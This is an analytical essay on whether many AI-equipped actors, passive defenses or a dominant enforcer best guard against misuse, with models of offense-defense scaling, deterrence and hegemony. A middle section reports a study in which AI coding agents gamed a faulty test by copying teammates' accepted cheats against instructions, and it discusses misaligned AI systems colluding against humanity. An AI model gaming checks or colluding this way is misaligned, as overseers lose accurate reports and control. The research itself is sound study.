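Buterin's argument assumes that well-equipped defenders can do roughly what the attacker can do. Paul Christiano's **strategy-stealing assumption** generalizes this idea. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could form 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AI. If the AI has a good plan for gaining money, factories or political influence, each group can follow the same plan for its own benefit. The AI and the 99 groups are then in the same position, so each should end up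 with about 1 percent of the influence on average, leaving humans with about 99 percent.

The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it. The assumption also favors majorities, because a plan that depends on cooperating with everyone who shares your values works better for a large group, and a small group can't copy it.

The same reasoning applies to misuse if the 1 percent belongs to a malicious person with obedient AI. It suggests that this person couldn't steadily gain power relative to everyone else, because others would be using equally good AI to increase their own. Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable starting point and looks for ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to align their AI, but several other problems remain even if they can.

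For misuse, the most serious problem is that destroying can be easier than protecting. If one group out of 100 doesn't care who survives, it can threaten to release a plague. The other 99 could make plagues of their own, but those wouldn't protect anyone from the first. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that people find destructive uses for a new technology sooner than constructive ones, because destroying things is easier than building them. They expect each major invention to bring a period of shock before laws and customs catch up. A hidden attacker also has an advantage, because the majority can't copy the plans of an opponent it doesn't know about.

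Blackmail is a related problem. The owner of 1 percent could threaten to destroy the world unless the others hand over half of it, and people who want to keep living in it can't credibly make the same threat. Christiano is unsure how serious this is. He worries less about reckless people causing a catastrophe by accident, because he thinks it is much easier to kill everyone on purpose, but that offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse.

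An attacker may also gain by being single-minded. If the hostile 1 percent spends all its resources on gaining power while the other 99 percent spend only a tenth of theirs, the attacker accounts for about 9 percent of the total effort (1 unit out of 10.9). It may also coordinate better than the majority. Christiano considers neither problem decisive, because he expects people to coordinate fairly well and a majority can tax those who are accumulating too much.

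Finally, if an AI does whatever its owner wants, its safety depends on the owner's judgment. An attacker who can't defeat the AI may be able to deceive the owner. Few people would want to avoid this by cutting themselves off from anyone who might manipulate them, which is why Buterin so strongly emphasizes AI that helps people recognize manipulation.

Strategy-stealing is therefore a good reason to expect a balance among actors who compete for wealth and influence. It offers much less protection against the apocalyptic residual, who aren't trying to win that competition.

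### Making attacks a bad bet

In October 1984 the Irish Republican Army bombed a hotel in Brighton where Margaret Thatcher and most of the British cabinet were staying. Thatcher survived, and the IRA said "we have only to be lucky once," while its targets would have to be lucky always. Security professionals call this asymmetry the defender's dilemma.

Sometimes the attacker has the harder task. The computer security specialist Richard Bejtlich argued in 2009 that an intruder in a network must avoid leaving any sign a defender might notice, while the defender needs to notice only one. David Bianco, another security specialist, named this the **attacker's dilemma**. For example, if an attack takes ten steps and each has an independent 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance that at least one alarm sounds is about 65 percent.

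Some writers on AI governance think deterrence could let many powers live together without a ruler. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the chance of getting caught, the penalty if caught, and the gain from success. Defenders can influence all three. Inspections and monitoring raise the chance of detection, the loss of trade or allies punishes a state that attacks, and passive defense reduces what an attack can achieve.

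Large plots are also harder to hide because they leave more traces and involve more people, any of whom might talk, as Edward Snowden did about American surveillance in 2013. Defenders can keep their own abilities secret too, so a plotter never knows which step is safe. If the threatened powers stand together, each additional peaceful power strengthens their alliance, even though more powers also means more potential aggressors.

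None of this requires a single enforcer, but the other actors must know whom to punish. This is difficult when there are many suspects, and each can hope that another will be blamed. Some governments also attack out of spite or an old grievance, or because they misjudge their chances.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) models civilizations that are unsure of one another's intentions and finds that even well-meaning ones may strike first out of fear. It concludes that peace in such conditions depends on a well-coordinated international approach, with help from alliances such as the United Nations. Governments therefore need ways to show that they aren't planning an attack, as well as ways to detect one.

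Against the apocalyptic residual, detection helps only if it comes early enough for someone to stop the attack.

Seth Herd warns in his 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the first owner of self-improving AI to attack would probably win. He thinks superintelligence would remove the attacker's dilemma, which assumes that the victims survive the first attack, can punish the attacker, and can watch every place where someone might prepare an attack. A superintelligence with hidden factories and new weapons could make these assumptions false, and it wouldn't need human accomplices who might leak the plan. Herd accepts that the dilemma may hold for less capable AI, and that this might give the AI's owners time to agree on a ban.

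This is a serious objection if a superintelligence can grow without anyone noticing. Factories need materials and energy and should become harder to hide as they multiply, but a new weapon might need little of either. Herd fears that a world with many owners of such AI could survive only with surveillance everywhere. Surveillance controlled jointly by several powers would be no less intrusive than a hegemon's.

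### Whether many AI systems are independent checks

A world with many AI systems is safer only if they don't all fail together. Suppose three systems each screen every order for dangerous materials, and each misses one bad order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad order in a thousand. But if they all miss the same orders, they will still miss one in ten, so the second and third systems add no protection.

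Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises this objection to Buterin. Even if there were hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies instead of three to five, they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data. Text from one model can also end up in another's training data and make the second model behave like the first. Demski adds that in AI 2027, the defensive technology would come from AI, and all the best AI systems are on the same side. They could fail to build the defenses that would stop them, or build them poorly.

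Lukas Finnveden likewise expects that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson is less pessimistic, since a single defector could expose the rest, and humans can offer it a deal backed by their laws. This dispute matters less for misuse, where the AI systems obey their operators. Shared weaknesses are still a danger there, because a trick that gets one model to help with an attack may also work on its competitors.

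AI systems can also become more alike after training, by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to test whether cheating spreads this way. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its plan before running it. The agents ran on six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but about four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

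Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions were not to try to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't finish the task properly. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the test's wrong answer.

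Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a file that showed their teammates' submissions and which ones had been accepted for passing the tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the file was empty and there was no example to copy, 33 percent cheated, mainly because they were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

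In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the next agent could still see the cheat in the file, nearly always with a note that the reviewer had rejected it, and 59 of 172 agents cheated anyway.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors without being told whether it had been accepted. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

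Warnings helped, especially early ones. In one set of teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one honest agent warned the team and 2 after two warnings. But when the file already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

These results support part of Demski's objection. Agents that looked reliable individually failed together once they could see each other's work, so testing each AI separately may overstate how much protection a group of them provides. But the AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat even though it ran on the same model as the agents it was checking, so similar training did not stop it from being a good check. The reviewer had no way to keep rejected work away from other agents, though, and Vaid suggests testing one next.

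The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixture of models might therefore resist the spread of cheating better than many copies of one model, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The study is only indirect evidence about misuse by people. No human attacker took part, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and the agents broke their instructions, whereas a misused AI follows its instructions. The study doesn't show that an AI guarding a laboratory would help a terrorist because another AI had done so. Its lesson for defenders who plan to use large teams of AI agents is to keep some of the checkers separate and not to let a flawed automatic test decide what counts as acceptable.

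### Resilience as the main defense

Buterin accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends a similar policy based on a very different forecast. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the overall approach to catastrophic risks.

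Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organization. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but expect people and organizations to change more slowly. They want several kinds of defense against AI risks, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning models and trying to keep them out of the wrong hands can't be enough.

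Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. Critics who assume this concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a slower pace can buy valuable time, but they want to use that time to reform institutions rather than preserve existing ones unchanged.

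But slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention. An attacker can use a new ability at once, while a company may need years to reorganize its work around AI. Hospitals, schools and small government offices have to adapt slowly. The period before they catch up with attackers could be the most dangerous part of the transition, which Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect to be smooth.

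Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience because keeping AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single barrier. One discovery that makes models much cheaper to train could break it, and the damage would be worse in a society with no other defenses. Resilience spreads the work among many organizations, so no single failure defeats the whole defense, but it requires many more of them to act. Governments have to pass laws, fund defenses, build early warning systems and share information with the people who run hospitals and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government isn't known for doing these things well, and that this is partly why restrictions on a few AI companies look so tempting.

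## Mathematical models of attack, defense and enforcement

Supporters of a balance among many actors say enough spending on protection makes attacks fail. Supporters of a common enforcer reply that one gap is enough for a disaster. Both claims are about quantities, so simple mathematical models help show how much defense would be enough and which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Why more spending can favor attackers first and defenders later

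A **contest success function** takes the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D, and gives the degree of success the attacker can expect. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses such functions to examine what happens when both investments grow together.

Many definitions of the offense-defense balance treat it as a fixed ratio, so an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses should need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio often changes with the amount spent. A wall along half a border does little good, because invaders can walk around it. Doubling its length closes the border, so the second half of the money buys far more safety than the first.

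The paper's model of a ground invasion has a border with several crossing points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points, but only a limited number of soldiers can fight effectively in one place. Defenders also have an advantage in each battle. One illustration has ten crossing points, and attackers need twice the defenders' numbers to break through.

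Suppose a point has room for 10,000 soldiers. If each army has 10,000, the attacker sends everyone to one point, meets 1,000 defenders, loses 2,000 soldiers and gets 8,000 through. If each army has 20,000, 12,000 get through. The number is still 12,000 with armies of 30,000, but it falls to 8,000 with armies of 40,000 and to zero with armies of 50,000. At that size, the defender has 5,000 soldiers at every point, enough to stop the largest force that fits there.

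Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, because growth at first helps the attacker exploit gaps and later lets the defender fill them. Their example is the Normandy landings of 1944, when Allied disinformation made Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany might have held all of those sites more easily.

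The pattern matters for AI because software is easy to copy. A new technology can create a new form of conflict or change how an existing one works, but it can also multiply what each side already does. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to do a lot of this, for instance by searching for software flaws.

### An example with 100 software flaws

A zero day is a software flaw that the developers and users don't know about. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, an attacker gains one whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them, the attacker gets N × p × (1 − p) zero days on average.

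In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender each have probability p of finding any given flaw. A flaw is useful to the attacker if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker holds at least one useful flaw is therefore 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
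|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

At the top of the table, both sides are too weak to find many flaws. At the bottom, both find almost all of them, and the defender has fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. The dangerous range in between is very wide. A defender who improves from finding 1 percent of the flaws to finding 99 percent is no safer if the attacker has improved equally.

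Defenders must find an even larger share of the flaws in larger programs. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, each side would have to find 99.999 percent of them before the attacker's chance of success fell to 10 percent.

The danger at intermediate values of p depends on how many zero days an attacker needs. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the average number of zero days falls from 25 to 9 as p rises from 50 to 90 percent. This helps against an attacker who needs several. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear site, used four zero days in Windows. But when p is 90 percent, an attacker who needs only one still has an almost 100 percent chance of having it.

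In this model, the same improvement in AI can help either attackers or defenders, depending on how good both already are. This fits the argument in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that it is better to ask how AI shifts the balance, and probably not very useful to ask which side has the advantage, because governments will want to push the balance toward defense wherever it starts.

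It is also hard to improve defenses without helping attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may help malicious actors find and exploit them.

The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that the two sides discover flaws independently, since people who use similar AI tools may find similar flaws. If both sides found the same 50 flaws out of 100, the attacker would have no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They expect defenders to win in the long run if their tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

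### Unequal access, late patches and new flaws

The defender eventually gains the advantage only if both sides improve together. Suppose attackers have AI that finds 99 out of 100 flaws, while a small hospital finds only 50. The attackers then know of about 50 flaws that the hospital has missed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in security, notes that attackers lack the capacity to exploit every vulnerability. Some of these organizations may have been safe only because nobody had time to attack them, and AI gives attackers more time.

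Inequality can also favor the defender. If defenders can already find 99 percent of the flaws while attackers still find 1 percent, the attackers have only about a 1 percent chance of holding a useful one. In the example, a defensive window gives defenders this advantage if they use it.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one, but users have installed only 90 percent of the defender's patches before the attack. The attacker then has about ten usable flaws. If users had installed every patch, the attacker would have had only about a 10 percent chance of having even one. Fixing also lagged behind finding in an American government contest, where an AI system found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

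The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Real programs change constantly, and AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities. A defender who has searched the old code almost perfectly may still know little about flaws in a recent update.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue that keeps refilling. AI increases the rate at which attackers arrive, but it also increases the rates at which defenders discover and patch vulnerabilities. If attackers arrive too fast, the number of successful exploits grows without limit. The best division of a fixed defense budget minimizes the average number of exploits and lets the system withstand more attackers before this happens. Defenders therefore have to keep pace with attackers indefinitely to stay safe.

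*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short forum post, observes that defenders can rule out whole categories of vulnerability by writing software with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended. A flaw-by-flaw model leaves out this option. It reduces the number of flaws in the program, so it helps even if attackers are better at searching for them.

### Where defenders can't fill every gap

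Offensive-then-defensive scaling does not always occur. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce it: (1) a fully defended point is safe, (2) a defender with enough money can cover every point, (3) lower spending leaves gaps worth exploiting, and (4) an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 90 percent chance of hitting it. On average, one missile in ten gets through, so the ship takes one hit from ten missiles and a hundred from a thousand. Doubling both arsenals doubles the damage. To prevent this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several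 attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

They leave attacks with pathogens and most forms of terrorism to future work, which is a large omission for the debate about misuse. The four conditions still suggest what to look for. A city has a finite number of buildings, and a good air filter works against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen before, so filters could in principle cover every building, though at great cost. A vaccine against one virus, by contrast, leaves the attacker free to design another.

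Policing looks more like missile defense than software patching, because a patch fixes a vulnerability permanently while policing has to continue. If each plotter has a fixed chance of evading the police, doubling the number of plotters doubles the expected number of attacks, even if the police force also doubles. To keep attacks from rising as more people become capable of them, the police have to stop a larger share of plots, or something has to deter those people from trying.

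### When the threat of punishment is enough

Deterrence can be written as a simple condition. Let d be the probability that the authorities detect an attack and stop it, G the attacker's gain from success, and L the attacker's loss if caught. If staying peaceful is worth zero, an attack does not pay when

dL > (1 − d)G.

The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the expected gain. Rearranging gives d > G/(G + L), the detection rate that deterrence requires. The chance of detection must exceed 10 percent if the punishment is nine times the gain, and 50 percent if the two are equal.

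Passive defense makes deterrence easier by reducing the expected gain from an attack. If the punishment is again nine times the gain, and defenses defeat nine out of ten attacks that the authorities fail to detect, the detection rate needed for deterrence falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds something similar in a model of cybersecurity where AI also lets attackers erode the defenses. At first, when defenders spend more, attackers may respond by using more AI, because there is more defense to erode. Further spending makes AI attacks unprofitable, and attackers give them up, if AI can erode the defenses only slightly. But defenders can't count on reaching that point at a moderate cost when the erosion is deep.

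For states, the assumption that peace is worth zero can be badly wrong, because a government that expects a rival to attack also expects to lose by waiting. Suppose an undetected attack gains 10, a detected one loses 90, and the chance of detection is even. An attack is then worth −40 on average, so a government that feels safe will not attack. A government that expects to lose 50 by waiting will attack because it expects to lose less that way, even though it still expects to end up worse off than it is now. This is an example of the security dilemma. Heavier punishment can prevent the attack, but so can anything that reassures the frightened government.

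The condition fails for the apocalyptic residual because L is close to zero for someone who is ready to die, so almost no detection rate short of certainty will deter them. Deterrence is nearly as hard for someone who cares about punishment but values destruction enormously. If G is 10,000 times L, the detection rate has to exceed 99.99 percent.

Bostrom goes further and calls deterrence inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught." In the formula, certain detection would prevent every attack, because d includes only attacks that the authorities stop. Bostrom's point holds when they catch the attacker afterward, since arresting someone who has already released a pathogen does not protect people from it.

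Against undeterrable people, then, detection helps only by stopping a share d of their attacks.

### How much a gap in policing matters

A second invented example applies this to a world of eight billion people. If one person in a million is undeterrable, the low end of Bostrom's guess, there are about 8,000 such people. Suppose 1 percent of them, or 80, gain the means to cause a catastrophe and each tries once. If policing stops 99 percent of the attempts, 0.8 remain on average. If passive defense stops 99 percent of those, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.008, which means the chance of at least one is a bit less than one in a hundred.

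Now suppose that one state with 5 percent of the world's population does no policing. It has four of the 80 attackers, and all four reach the passive defenses. The other 76 face the police as before, and on average 0.76 of them get through. Passive defense reduces the total of 4.76 attempts to about 0.048 expected catastrophes.

| Policing | Share of remaining attacks that passive defense stops | Expected catastrophes |
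|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 |
| 99% effective everywhere | None | 0.8 |
| 99% effective everywhere | 99% | 0.008 |
| None in a state with 5% of the population, 99% elsewhere | 99% | 0.048 |
| None in that state, 99% elsewhere | 99.9% | 0.005 |
| None anywhere | 99.99% | 0.008 |

The state without policing has a twentieth of the world's people, but it makes the danger six times as great. Even if the other states stopped every plotter on their own territory, the total danger would fall only from 0.048 to 0.04.

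If a new group of 80 attackers appeared every year for 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 33 percent with policing everywhere and about 91 percent with the gap.

The strongest formal reason for a common enforcer is that when attackers can't be deterred and a single success harms everyone, each country's safety depends on policing in all the others. Bostrom compares a state that refuses the necessary safeguards to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

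The best reply is in the last two rows of the table. If passive defense stops 99.9 percent of attacks instead of 99 percent, the world with the gap in policing is safer than the world with universal policing was at 99 percent. If it stops 99.99 percent, the world can do without policing and still match the original result. Passive defense works against attackers from any country, so it matters less whether every government cooperates. Whether anyone can build defenses this good is a practical question, and the answer may differ between computer networks and epidemics.

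The example makes assumptions that favor the defenders. It treats the two layers as independent, but the people who escape the police may be the most skillful, and so the most likely to get past passive defenses too. If passive defense stopped only 90 percent of them, the expected number of catastrophes with universal policing would be 0.08 instead of 0.008. The example also assumes that each attacker tries only once, when some may try again.

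The example also ignores false accusations. A worldwide monitoring system that wrongly accused one person in 10,000 would accuse 800,000 innocent people to find about 80 plotters.

### When nobody knows how many attackers it takes

Each attack in the example is a catastrophe if it succeeds, so halving the number of attackers would halve the danger. Bostrom's own estimate is that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The results differ because the two calculations make different assumptions about the weapon.

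Bostrom leaves open how many attackers a future weapon would require. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required could be anywhere from 1 to 8,000, the chance of that is about 8 percent.

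By the same reasoning, even policing that is excellent by ordinary standards would remove only about half of the risk. If all 8,000 people had the means and the police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 would remain. That would be enough for devastation in almost half of the cases, because the weapon might need only a few users. This is why Bostrom insists on near-perfect reliability.

Passive defense has the same effect in this calculation. If only one attack in a hundred can succeed, devastation requires a hundred times as many attackers. The argument therefore supports very reliable protection of some kind, but does not by itself favor policing over better defenses.

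### Weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary round, low-lying island where each citizen owns a slice of land and decides how high to build the dike along its shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone. Economists call flood protection on such an island a **weakest-link public good**, because the smallest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets.

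Hirshleifer contrasted this with two other cases. Many public goods depend on the total of everyone's contributions. Others depend only on the best contribution, as when one laboratory discovers a vaccine that the whole world can use.

Policing against a civilization-ending weapon is close to a weakest-link good, but the size of the unpoliced population also matters. In the example with 80 attackers, if attackers stayed where they were, a state with 0.1 percent of the world's population could abandon policing and raise the danger by only about 10 percent. But attackers might move, and if one in ten of those elsewhere went to the larger state without policing, expected catastrophes would rise from 0.048 to about 0.12. The more freely attackers can travel, the closer policing comes to a pure weakest-link good, as in Hirshleifer's island example.

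Passive defense combines several kinds of good. Only one group has to invent a better air filter or prove that a program is secure, and others can then copy the result. Installing filters mainly protects the people in the building, though it also slows an epidemic for everyone else. A country can therefore gain a lot from passive defense even if its neighbors do nothing.

Weakest-link goods may not always need somebody to compel the laggards. Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision of these goods falls short by much less than it does when only the total contribution matters. People usually contribute too little to a public good because they hope to benefit from what others contribute. This temptation is smaller with a weakest-link good, because a person who builds a low dike gets flooded too.

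This helps most when countries want similar levels of protection and can afford them. If a poor government is willing to police its laboratories but lacks the money, other countries can pay. Bostrom's surveillance system would become affordable at $140 per person per year. At that price, monitoring the 400 million people in the example's unpoliced state would cost $56 billion a year, or a little over $7 for each person in the rest of the world. A dominant power might pay for much of this itself, as hegemonic stability theory would suggest, but a group of countries could also share the cost.

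Money is less likely to persuade a government that objects to surveillance on principle or thinks the danger is exaggerated. Other governments then have to choose between pressuring it and improving passive defenses. The arithmetic explains why they would want that state to comply, but it doesn't show that one country has to do the enforcing, because a coalition that could reliably close the gap would produce the same numbers.

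### Why an even balance can be worst for states

In the policing example, the attackers are people living under governments. Governments can also attack one another, and a rule that reduces terrorism may not reduce war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models war between governments and reaches a surprising result about dominant powers.

Their model has two identical states. Each decides how much of its wealth to spend on arms and whether to attack. War permanently eliminates the loser, and the winner takes over the loser's territory and no longer needs an army. The number m measures the advantage of attacking. If the attacker has arms a and the defender has arms b, the attacker wins with probability ma/(ma + b). With equal arms, the attacker's chance of winning is 25 percent when m is one-third, 50 percent when m is 1, and 91 percent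 when m is 10.

When defense has a large advantage, small armies can deter an attack, and both states can spend most of their wealth on other things. As attacking gets easier, keeping the peace takes larger armies. Bressler and colleagues mention Nazi Germany, where military spending rose from 1 percent of national output in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938. Its leaders wanted conquest anyway, but the cost of the army also made a lasting peace harder to afford. If attacking becomes easy enough in the model, no affordable army can deter it, and the states fight.

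Making attack even easier can then leave the states better off, partly because the size of an army matters less when victory depends more on striking first. If the two armies are equal and m is 1, making the attacker's army 1 percent larger adds about 0.25 percentage points to its chance of victory. If m is 10, it adds only about 0.08 points, so each state has less reason to spend its wealth on arms.

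Wars also end sooner when m is higher. In the version of the model that divides a war into separate operations, each operation has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, so an average war takes 11 operations when m is 0.1, two when m is 1, and 1.1 when m is 10.

Napoleon's campaigns illustrate both effects. In 1805 he invaded Austria with 210,000 men, in conditions that suited a fast attack, and occupied Vienna in just over two months. To invade Russia, where distance and poor supplies favored the defender, he assembled 685,000 men and spent half a year preparing. Most of those men died, deserted or were captured.

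The states' welfare therefore follows a U shape as offensive advantage grows. States do best when defense is strong, second best when offense is strong, and worst when neither has a strong advantage, because they then pay for large armies or fight long wars.

The right-hand side of the U is a formal argument for hegemony. A quick conquest leaves one government with no rival to arm against. Bressler and colleagues suggest that this happened in Japan around 1600, when siege cannons and permanent armies helped end more than a century of civil war. But the left-hand side is higher. If passive defenses make conquest very difficult, states can have peace and small armies without one state ruling the rest. The model also suggests that partial progress in offensive weapons could be especially harmful, by moving the world from strong defense toward the middle of the U.

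Strong offense is second best only under certain conditions. If even a guaranteed winner would lose more from war than it gained, neither state attacks, however easy attacking is. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and think it may hold today for many countries that have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. For those countries, new AI weapons that favor the attacker would not make war worthwhile unless other inventions, such as effective missile defense, also weakened nuclear retaliation.

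The welfare gain also depends on leaders judging the balance correctly. Many governments have started wars expecting to win quickly and then fought for years, as Germany did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941. The model has only two states, so nobody can form an alliance against an aggressor. It also omits accidental nuclear war and the possibility that a bad regime becomes harder to remove once it controls more territory.

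It also leaves out small groups. A conqueror who ended the rivalry between states would still have to stop the apocalyptic residual, which the conquest might have enlarged.

Bressler and colleagues say their analysis does not imply that uniting the whole world by conquest would make people better off, partly because oceans and mountains still favor defenders. They consider voluntary federation better than conquest because it removes the need for arms without a war. But each state has to trust the others to keep sharing power after it has given up the means to defend itself.

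## Historical evidence on dominant powers and on attack versus defense

States have seldom given up the means to defend themselves, but they have often coexisted with a power much stronger than the rest. Since the 1970s, scholars of international politics have debated whether such periods are more orderly and, if so, whether the strongest power is the reason.

### Why a leading power might pay for order

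The economist Charles Kindleberger began the argument over whether the world economy needs a dominant power in 1973 with *The World in Depression*, a history of the 1930s slump. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a chapter on the debate that followed, explains that Kindleberger thought a stable world economy needs some country to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad during slumps, and provide emergency money in a financial crisis. Britain did this in the late nineteenth century and the United States did it after 1945. Between the world wars, Britain was too weak and the United States was unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer."

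Stability is a public good, so countries are tempted to let others provide it. But a very large country may benefit enough from stability to make providing it worthwhile even if no other country contributes. This is the core of **hegemonic stability theory**, which Keohane (1982) describes in *The demand for international regimes* as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state dominates.

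Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues that powerful states build an order that serves their own interests. Rising states later try to change the rules, and keep trying as long as they expect to gain more than they lose. The order therefore lasts only while no other state is strong enough to challenge the dominant one.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane replied that the logic of public goods does not limit leadership to one state. Suppose that policing dangerous laboratories worldwide costs $100 billion a year. A country that gains $150 billion from it will pay alone. If that country declines and gains only $60 billion, it will stop. But if two other countries gain $50 billion each, the three gain $160 billion in total, and each can gain more than it pays if they share the cost. The group has to be small enough for its members to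 notice when one stops paying.

Keohane also argued that cooperation can outlast the leader who started it. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, states can punish cheating later, and existing institutions help them find out who cheated. Snidal (1985) goes further in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, using simple models to show that a leader's decline can leave the world better off, with the benefits more fairly shared. For example, smaller states may start contributing once they can no longer rely on the leader to do everything.

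The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Cohen notes that the political scientist Stephen Krasner compared American and British dominance with the openness of world trade and found that the theory explained only three of the six periods between 1820 and the 1970s. The economist Barry Eichengreen found evidence on both sides in the history of international money. Keohane's alternative has not been cleanly tested either. The American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in the mid-1970s but then mostly leveled off, and Keohane later conceded that the title *After Hegemony* had been premature.

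Kindleberger's theory is also mostly about public goods that a leader can provide by itself, while policing is closer to a weakest-link good. A rich country can make up for others' failure to lend by lending more, but it can't make up for another country's failure to watch its laboratories.

### War under one superpower

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with no military equal. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that this arrangement would last and would be peaceful, because no state would start a war for world leadership that it could not hope to win. He argued that the United States could also calm disputes among other major powers, because everyone knew which side would win if it intervened, and that the main danger was that the United States might lose interest.

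The political scientist Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that a single superpower rules out war between superpowers, but argues that it makes other wars more likely. A small state that quarrels with the superpower has no rival superpower to protect it and can't be sure of being left alone, so it may try to build stronger weapons, perhaps nuclear ones. The superpower may then attack to stop it. If the superpower withdraws from world affairs instead, other states may fight each other.

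Monteiro compares how often great powers fought from 1816 to 2011. A great-power year is one year for one great power, so five great powers account for five great-power years every year.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
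| Wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The last row, calculated from Monteiro's figures, changes the ranking. A great power was more likely to be at war when it was the only one, but there were more wars involving great powers when there were several, and the fewest when there were two. The final column covers only 22 years and one country, so it may reflect American decisions more than the effects of having one superpower.

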